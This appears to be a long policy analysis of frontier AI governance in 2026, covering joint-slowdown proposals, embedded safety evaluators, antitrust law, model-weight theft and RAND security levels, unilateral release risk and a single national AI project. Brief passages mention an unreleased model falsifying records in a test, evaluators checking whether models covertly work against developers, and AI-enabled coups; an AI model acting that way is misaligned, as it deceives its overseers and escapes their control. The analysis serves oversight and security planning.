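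Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded without endorsing a joint slowdown. He argued that developers already have a strong reason to correct their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. He compared this to a carmaker that holds back a faster model until it is safe but doesn't give up on building better cars, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, likewise said that a company should not release a product if it lacks confidence in its safety (ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). Neither argument accounts well for the summer's break-ins, which happened in tests, before any customer could complain.

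Other critics asked who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was encouraging a race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead, had been profitable for two quarters and was preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that new regulations would burden small companies that could not afford to comply.

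The model partly supports this suspicion, since a slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit the leader most. It also shows why a leader might sincerely want a slowdown, since only a secure lead allows it to take full precautions. Overseers can check whether a proposed limit would bind Anthropic as tightly as a smaller competitor, since guessing at Amodei's motives can't settle the matter.

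### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR, they promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary and lets the companies decide how fast to develop AI.

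By December both Anthropic and OpenAI had signed up evaluators, but on terms that differed a good deal.

| Evaluator | Developer | Work | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Tests of models, alignment and safeguards | Anthropic pays it and has other business with it |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | OpenAI approves the staff it may interview |
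| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, at first |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a role in which evaluators would watch training, follow release decisions, speak directly to employees and check that the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. It would fund Accenture directly for now, but preferred pooled or government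 funding in the long term.

Accenture's independence was in doubt from the start. It had run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day the two companies announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own money. Some critics doubt that METR is independent either, since it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives give it money.

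OpenAI's four agreements, signed on 16 November, are more detailed but narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) reports that Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months and that Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. None of the four agreements provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the central purpose of Amodei's proposal. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) notes that OpenAI admitted METR's assignment is less extensive than METR proposed. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the admission comes from OpenAI's announcement.

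Access to staff is another weak point. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantial conversation, so employees can't easily use this route to report a problem quietly. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, that no standards existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

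Still, the evaluators will see far more than the companies saw when they tested each other's models in 2025. They will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do not seem to have announced comparable arrangements by December. At most two of the developers had begun placing evaluators inside, and neither had given them the full access of an employee across all its work. Joel Thayer nevertheless wrote in Townhall as though the accord had already put evaluators inside every company that signed it.

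### The legal obstacle to a joint slowdown

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither of two competitors races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither races than if both do. They reject this as a description of countries, partly because racing itself adds catastrophic risks. For companies that face such incentives, an obvious solution is an enforceable agreement to slow down.

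American competition law makes it risky for AI developers to agree to delay better models. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree to restrict their output, and a court could treat such a delay as a restriction, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Existing protection for joint research covers only part of what the companies might want to do. A company that pauses alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, does not face this risk.

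Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust obstacle is. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have made things harder for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols that delayed releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law already allows restraints that are necessary to a legitimate collaboration, including one to prevent a catastrophe.

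A safety agreement can also reduce safety. European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, Clubic reports. AI developers that agreed on a common set of tests could also promise each other not to go beyond them. A regulator would then have no better practice to point to.

American officials have given companies clearer guidance on sharing information than on coordinating their speed. A 2014 policy statement from the two federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the agencies'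 broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and no replacement had appeared by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, however, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

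AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption drew criticism. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a small group of companies write the rules. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar resistance in Congress.

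Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to discussion and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concrete concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance, and companies can already ask it to review a planned collaboration. But its approval would not prevent private parties from bringing antitrust cases. No exemption seems to have followed by December.

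Thayer argued that the White House accord should end the request. The accord makes it easier for each company to hire evaluators, but it doesn't give rivals permission to agree on a speed limit. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would remove the need for that permission, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), therefore proposes principles for legislation.

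Consolidation would remove the need for an agreement between competitors, although creating a single owner by merger would raise antitrust questions of its own.

### Can companies race to be safer?

Amodei argues for a race to the top, in which a careful developer's commercial success can push its rivals to compete on safety. In the model, this would make precautions a smaller disadvantage, or even an advantage. The argument favours having several developers, since a sole developer has no rivals to compete with on safety.

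The best evidence from 2026 that competition can strengthen oversight is Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, which he made on the day Amodei published his essay. Two months later, OpenAI had agreements with four outside organisations. The July attack and the White House accord had also put pressure on OpenAI, which cited the accord in its announcement. But Anthropic had set a standard before the accord existed, and critics could compare OpenAI's actual terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access".

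A company can also win immediate praise by matching a rival's promise, then save money by limiting the access it gives evaluators. Full access is expensive and may expose faults. Anthropic faced a similar temptation when it chose a business partner as its first evaluator.

Anthropic's commercial success is weak evidence that the market rewards caution. The company has a reputation for caution, but it also has one of the most capable models, so its customers may be paying mainly for capability. Its decision in February to weaken its promise to pause suggests that its managers didn't expect the market to reward a long delay.

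Zuckerberg's point about customers is strongest for faults they can see themselves. A business will soon notice if an assistant deletes its files, but not if an unreleased model falsified records in a test or a developer skipped a month of checks. For developers to compete on those matters, evaluators would need to publish findings that buyers, insurers and regulators can compare across companies. OpenAI's evaluators have planned reports that cover different questions and periods, and Anthropic has no agreed format for Accenture's reports.

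## Theft and reckless release when there are many developers

A company in a close race may spend less time on security as well as on testing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that if someone steals the company's model weights, the harm can spread far beyond the company, because the thief can remove the model's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted copy. One theft may be enough to cause this harm, which is an argument for having fewer developers.

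### The chance of at least one theft

Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, and their risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Over three years it rises to 79%. By this measure, a single project would be safer than the five firms if its own yearly chance of a theft were below 41%, about four times that of each firm.

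Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, because it would have a larger security budget and government protection. But it might also provoke more serious attacks, and do so before its defences were ready. RAND (2024) notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the number of attempts matters too. Suppose the 10% figure describes one serious attempt on each firm every year. If a single project cut the success rate to 5% and faced the same five attempts, its yearly chance of a theft would be 23%. That chance would rise to 40% with ten attempts and 43% with eleven. Halving the success rate would therefore stop being an advantage if attackers tried slightly more than twice as often.

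However, the firms' risks may not be independent. Developers buy chips and software from some of the same suppliers, and in 2026 four of them trusted the same testing contractor. If half of each firm's risk came from one shared flaw, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 28%, but the chance of losing all five models in the same year would rise from one in 100,000 to 5%.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance that the leading model is stolen |
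|---|---|---|
| Five firms, independent risks | 41% | 10% |
| Five firms, half the risk from a shared flaw | 28% | 10% |
| Five firms, all the risk from a shared flaw | 10% | 10% |
| One project, five attempts at 5% each | 23% | 23% |
| One project, eleven attempts at 5% each | 43% | 43% |

For an overseer who worries about criminals getting any capable model, the middle column is more relevant, and it often favours a single project. The last column, which favours the five firms, matters more if the main fear is that a rival government will take the best American model. The difference is smaller when two firms share the lead, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in late 2026, because a thief could then take either model, and the chance of losing at least one of them is 19%. Forethought reaches a similar view for different reasons. It thinks a merger would do more to keep weights from weaker thieves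 than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to keep trying.

### RAND's five security levels

These percentages are invented, and nobody has published reliable ones. RAND instead asked which attackers a developer could stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers, and defined five security levels, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

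| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Fewer people with access, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Critical protections in hardware, and four independent layers |
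| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

A developer would need years to prepare for SL5, the highest security level, and would give up a good deal of convenience. It would have to redesign its data centres, restrict access to the weights and put security ahead of keeping its systems running. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most determined states.

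*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. The non-profit task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The developer's internal network would have no outside connections. The model weights would stay in still more isolated areas, each inside one building, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave.

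Companies may want to train one model across several distant data centres, but under the draft they would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this limit might make such training impractical. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

A company that sells its models is also more exposed to theft because customers need to reach them online. In earlier work, RAND did not think off-the-shelf methods could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A single project that served only the government could avoid much of this exposure, but so could a private company that kept its model in-house. RAND is more optimistic in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), arguing that developers could already use proven technology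 to build facilities that protect models from advanced state attackers. These facilities run finished models for uses such as national security and emergency response, so developers would still need to protect the places where they train models.

### Where developers stand, and what they have lost

Developers say more about their security goals than about how close they are to meeting them. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced protections meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, before it had determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed them. These protections are close to RAND's third security level. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now gives high priority to preventing the theft and sabotage of its models. But the company has doubted that it could meet its own higher security requirements alone. Its policy of February 2026 separates what it will do itself from what it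 recommends for the whole industry.

Thiergart said in a talk, *Security*, that developers' current security levels are not public, and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research group IAPS, warns that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. An overseer therefore can't assume that any leading company has reached SL4.

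As of December 2026, no frontier developer seems to have confirmed the theft of a current flagship model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such intrusions also often last for years before anyone notices. RAND counted one earlier case, and arguably two, of a permanent leak of one of the most capable models of its day. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023, and the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed a leak in January 2024.

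Competitors can also copy some of a model's behaviour by distillation, without access to its weights. The result is a weaker imitation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A project that sold nothing to the public would largely prevent distillation by competitors, but independent researchers could not buy access to its models either.

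### The wartime atomic bomb and the people who leaked it

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, shows that a single secret project can still lose its secrets to spies. It had military security, government money and no domestic rival, and most of its roughly 125,000 workers did not know what they were building. Even so, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately passed information about the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists tested a close copy of it in August 1949, before Fuchs confessed in January 1950.

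The Manhattan Project alone can't show whether a single project leaks more than several would. Five competing bomb projects might have given Soviet intelligence more scientists to approach and weaker security to get past. The case does show that a government can keep most of a project's staff ignorant and still lose its main secret through a few people who need to know it. Fuchs and Hall acted from political conviction, so better pay would probably not have stopped them.

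A similar leak of model weights could be more damaging. The Soviet Union still had to spend years building reactors and factories to make plutonium. Someone with stolen weights skips training, the expensive part, and mainly needs computers to run the model. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

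The number of employees therefore matters as well as the number of sites. Suppose three firms employ 100 people each, and a government replaces them with a project of 1,000. If each employee has a 0.1% chance of leaking something vital in a given year, the three firms have a 26% chance of at least one leak and the project has a 63% chance. Vetting would have to cut the risk per person by 70% to bring the project's risk down to that of the firms. If the government merged the firms without hiring anyone, the staff would stay at 300 and there would be fewer buildings and computer systems to defend. The outcome depends on whether the government wants a merger mainly for safety or to speed up development.

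The project could also limit how many of the 1,000 had access to the weights. If 50 people had access and the risk per person stayed the same, the chance of a leak from one of them would be 5%. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. Limiting access is much less effective for protecting research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them, and researchers have to discuss their methods to do their work.

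### When the most optimistic developer decides

A dangerous model can also spread because its developer chooses to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this becomes more likely as the number of developers grows, even if they all mean well. Suppose several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each will take it if she thinks it would do more good than harm. Their estimates contain honest errors. The action goes ahead if even one person is optimistic enough, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the average.

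In their model, the action has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N agents sees V plus a random error. The probability that one agent wrongly thinks the value is positive is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. The probability that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula as for thefts. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 29% with two agents, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

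In AI, the action might be publishing the weights of a model with strong hacking skills. The problem is worst for this kind of release because the developer can't take the weights back. A company that sells access to a closed model can withdraw that access, though some harm may already have happened. Real companies also earn money and attention from releases, so they probably err towards optimism more than the actors in the theoretical model do.

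Merging the American firms would help less than these figures suggest if foreign developers could still publish. With five American and five foreign developers, all with access to the same kind of dangerous model, the chance of a mistaken release is 82%. Merging the five American ones leaves six decision-makers and lowers the chance to 65%. The foreign developers may reach that capability later, which would give others time to prepare.

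Separate developers can also reduce the risk by following what Bostrom and colleagues call a "principle of conformity", under which each agent becomes less willing to act alone. The agents might share their evidence, defer to the group or require a higher estimated benefit before they act. In one version of the model, in which actions are as likely to be good as bad, two agents should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require about 1. A law could go further and require several judges to approve a release. If at least three of five independent judges had to approve, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 58% to 3%. A release with a value of +1 would still go ahead 97% of the time, compared with 84% under a lone decision-maker. These figures assume that the judges' errors are independent, so a shared blind spot would make the panel less reliable.

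Veto power creates the opposite problem. If any one of five parties can block an action, the most pessimistic of them decides, and a beneficial release may never happen.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. For example, they say it may be too soon to judge whether the *Progressive* magazine made a mistake in the late 1970s when it published how a hydrogen bomb works. Its staff had worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public from scrutinising policy.

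Having several developers raises the chance that one will release a dangerous model, but also the chance that one will report a break-in its rivals would have kept quiet. This can help overseers, since one person or company can warn the public alone. Rules that discouraged every unilateral act would suppress these warnings along with dangerous releases. A rule that covered only the release of dangerous weights would avoid most of this problem.

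### How much a few months are worth

Preventing a theft achieves less if an equally capable model will soon be free to download. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models at four months, so a thief who took a new flagship's weights on its release day would gain about four months over someone who waited for an open equivalent. The gain would be about one month if the theft happened three months after release, and about six if it happened two months before. Security is therefore most valuable for the models that companies still keep in-house.

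Four months can still be useful to defenders. A software company with early access to a model that finds security flaws can fix its products before criminals have the same tool. The time is wasted if the company doesn't get access or is slow to release the fixes.

The lag may also depend partly on security. If some open-weight developers learn by distilling closed models, better protection against copying could put them further behind. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that a government could erase years of American advantage by stealing a leading model, which could also make the race more intense. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a lag of only months between public models, unless the thief also takes research methods or an unreleased system far ahead of the public ones.

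A few months could become more valuable if AI takes over more AI research. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for a developer close to fully automating that research. A thief could then use the stolen model to develop its successors, but would also need a large supply of chips. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they could make less use of a stolen model than its American owner could.

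### Common standards instead of a merger

A government could require the same security from several separate firms, which would help most if one of them were much weaker than the others. Suppose four firms each have a 5% yearly chance of having their weights stolen and a fifth has a 30% chance. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 43%, and bringing the fifth firm up to the others' standard cuts it to 23%. A single project facing five theft attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, would have the same 23% risk. A merger would need some further security advantage to do better.

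Forethought's researchers think the US government could provide or require strong security for several projects, though they say they are not experts on this. Companies that earn a great deal from AI might also accept expensive standards to keep operating. A legal requirement would reduce race pressure among domestic firms, but not from foreign competitors.

The deputy security chief of Anthropic and the security chief of OpenAI both contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests that rivals can work together on defence without merging. The draft builds on a widely used catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST has also drafted a guideline for AI data centres, but no one is obliged to follow it. In June 2026, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* reported that no federal agency was responsible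 for leading the response to an attack on data centres.

Reporting rules could help overseers judge how well a standard works. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, classes the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. If firms had to tell a regulator about thefts and serious attempts, the regulator could warn other firms, much as OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Such a rule, like the registry scientists proposed in October, would miss any theft the victim hadn't noticed.

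A common standard can also give every firm the same weakness. If all five buy the same approved product, a flaw in it exposes them all, and the risk becomes more like those in the shared-flaw rows of the first table. The SL5 draft partly avoids this by requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between facilities. A regulator could apply the same principle across companies by specifying what a defence must achieve and letting each company choose a different product.

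Very strict security would also reduce what overseers gain from having several developers. Under the SL5 draft, people with the most sensitive access could face restrictions on later employment, which would make it harder for a worried researcher to move to a rival. Outside evaluators would need the same vetting as staff, and each one would be another person who could leak something. A regulator could reduce this conflict by applying the strictest rules only to people who handle the weights, and by legally protecting researchers' right to discuss safety with evaluators and officials.

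## A single American project

Strict security is easier to impose on one organisation than on five, and some people would merge the American developers into a single national project for that reason alone. Supporters also argue that it would keep the United States ahead of China and put the most powerful systems under elected officials instead of chief executives.

### The case for merging the developers

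Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single American project in *The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the American government would be running AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028. He described his main claim as a forecast, but he also thought a government project was the only sane option.

Aschenbrenner imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing rather than literal nationalization, perhaps through a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government. The leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Private companies could develop civilian uses once the emergency had passed.

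His argument about China assumes that superintelligence would be decisive in war, so even a few months' lead could matter. A government project would pool Western chips and scientists to build a clear lead, then use part of that lead to solve safety problems. Competing companies would struggle to do this, since each would need the others to agree to slow down too.

He expected Chinese intelligence to make stealing model weights its top priority, and he thought a private company probably couldn't prevent the theft. Protecting the weights would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave.

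He also wanted a trustworthy chain of command for AI that would be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon. He argued that laws, courts and military norms have restrained American governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test. He added that the country does not let private companies own nuclear weapons as a safeguard against a military coup.

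A footnote in the same essay weakens this last argument. Aschenbrenner relies partly on generals to refuse illegal orders. But in the footnote, he observes that a company's chief executive could stage a coup without the staff's cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president who gave orders to AI systems could likewise act without the generals' cooperation.

Later in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

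Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The government could sign contracts with several competing developers, so the proposal is less clearly a case for consolidation than its name suggests.

Kuiken wanted the country to assume that China might surprise it at any time, without waiting for intelligence agencies to find that China was ahead. That premise may be a sensible precaution, but no evidence that China is behind could count against it. The Obsolete Newsletter called the commission's evidence "threadbare". When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese. His answer is a reason to prefer American ownership only if someone can control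 the system, so it doesn't address the danger Axios asked about.

### What the government launched

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order that compared the new programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order's aim differed from that of the commission's proposal. It told the Department of Energy to build a shared platform for using AI in science, with government supercomputers, federal research data, models for particular scientific fields and AI agents that could run experiments. It does not merge AI companies, restrict their training or let the department block their releases.

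The Department of Energy selected the first 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026. The figures below come from its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

| Type of institution | Projects it leads | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
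| Non-profits | 4 | 13 |
| Others | 0 | 14 |

Most of the awards are small by the standards of frontier AI. The Department of Energy offered teams $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months' work, or $6 million to $15 million over three years. The largest of the July projects, on building and running nuclear plants, is to get $60 million over three years. In October the department added 12 three-year awards totaling $159 million, on subjects such as fusion, geothermal energy and enzyme design. It also selected some shorter projects, and the first year's total came to 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

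Despite that title, the awards fund the use of AI in research, and none would pay for a frontier model. The October awards average about $13 million, a sixth of the estimate RAND cites for the cost of training GPT-4, released in 2023.

The frontier developers take part as separate suppliers. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A later list from the department includes the other three but not Anthropic. Anthropic still shares the lead at the frontier, so a company evidently doesn't need a place in the programme to build frontier models.

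The companies also provide some resources to the government. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that by July outside partners had promised more than $800 million in computing, access to models, expertise and money. By November industry had committed $2.5 billion and about 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The research teams usually own their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them (MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*).

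Congress has supported far less spending than Aschenbrenner predicted. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, FedScoop reports. A Senate draft capped funding for Genesis-related work at about $468 million, and Congress had not agreed on a final figure by late November. The programme's director, Darío Gil, said a lack of money was limiting its impact. He also disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the programme, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

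The Genesis Mission therefore spreads money among many institutions and leaves frontier development with the companies. A later government could use the mission's computers and vetting procedures to start a single project, but it would also need legal power over the developers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests the Defense Production Act as one possible source of that power. The act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government might effectively prevent frontier training anywhere else by directing enough chips to its own project, but this use of the act would be contentious without approval from Congress or the courts.

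### Racing and security

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought compared one Western project with several in more detail than Aschenbrenner or the commission did. They considered racing, information security and the concentration of power. They could not tell whether consolidation would improve security or reduce racing with China.

Merging the American firms would probably reduce racing among them, though the effect might be modest, since regulation could restrain separate firms too. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the chips would speed up American work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it. Developing AI faster now may also reduce race pressure later, because a country with a longer lead has more room to slow down.

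China might respond with a merger of its own or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Suppose the American merger would otherwise lengthen the US lead from seven months to 12. If China's response cut that lead by more than five months, the United States would end up with a shorter lead than before.

Even a longer lead improves safety only if someone is willing to use it to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson point out that the leaders of a project meant to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause at the crucial time. OpenAI's managers paused training in 2026 without asking a government's permission, but the head of a national project might have to persuade a president who had promised voters a victory.

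The effect on security is unclear because more serious attacks might cancel out a single project's better defences.

### Whether the project would defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that other governments know this and put their own survival first.

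On those assumptions, an American project could provoke a war. If China's leaders thought superintelligence was about to make their nuclear deterrent useless, they might attack data centres or chip factories before the project could finish. Its energy use, supply chains and staff would make the project hard to hide. Good security would give China a stronger reason to attack, because it could no longer keep pace by stealing the results. Gathering the work in a few protected places would also make it easier to destroy in one strike.

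China might hold back if it expected to win the race, but the race would then be close, and the Americans wouldn't have the spare months that Aschenbrenner wants to spend on safety.

The same assumptions make losing control more likely. To defeat every other military before anyone could respond, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving researchers little time to check whether methods that controlled weaker systems still worked. And a system that could defeat foreign armies would be just as dangerous to the country that built it.

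Katzke and Futerman think the two countries could avoid this race because both would prefer mutual restraint. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that believes its rival will hold back with probability *q* can expect 10*q* points from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing. It should hold back if *q* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%.

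Whether a country should hold back depends heavily on what it would gain by racing alone. If that were worth 9 points instead of 2, the country should hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will too. Someone who expects a lone winner to dominate the world safely might value racing alone even more highly, and above 10 points racing would always be the better choice. Katzke and Futerman's case therefore depends on convincing governments that even the winner would face the dangers they describe.

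They argue against racing to superintelligence, whether through one project or several companies. A single project that moved slowly and let foreign inspectors verify its limits would avoid many of these dangers. If AI's military benefits arrived gradually, other countries would have time to catch up and the dangers would be smaller, but the case for a crash programme would also be weaker.

### How a merger would concentrate power

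Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that consolidation would concentrate power, but unsure by how much. Katzke and Futerman similarly worry that whoever controlled a decisive military advantage over other countries would also have one over their fellow citizens.

One danger is that fewer people could expose wrongdoing. After a merger, the rival engineers best able to find a hidden fault would work for the organisation they used to criticise and could lose their jobs for embarrassing it. Academics and outside evaluators would still be independent, but they would need the project to give them access.

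A sole developer would also have no commercial reason to share its best systems. Today, a company that withholds its best model risks losing customers to a rival that sells its own. This competition helps capable AI reach businesses, newspapers, legislators and foreign governments, which can use it to check what powerful people tell them. Companies still restrict some models and keep others in-house for months, but a single project could keep its best models in-house for years. The longer gap would give a small group more opportunity to exploit its advantage.

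Finally, a single project would have closer ties to the president. A president has limited time, so the leaders of one project would get more attention than the leaders of each of five companies would. The project might gain access to the government's money, intelligence and legal powers, while the government would have one fewer independent organisation that could refuse it. Separate ownership provides only partial protection, because a president who wants an improper favour can ask all five companies and needs only one to agree. The other four could still warn the public, and their models could help detect or resist what the fifth had done.

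The nuclear chain of command is an awkward model for avoiding concentrated power, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with this arrangement and that members of Congress have proposed limits on it. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to make the decision, and an AI project could do the same. Gibbons also observes that the heads of AI companies make some very consequential decisions alone, so having several developers divides the power among several people but doesn't remove the problem. Those people can obstruct each other only as long as none of them is far ahead.

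### A secret loyalty under one developer and under five

Hadshar and Davidson's concern about coups is clearest in the case of a secret loyalty. Forethought later published a report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

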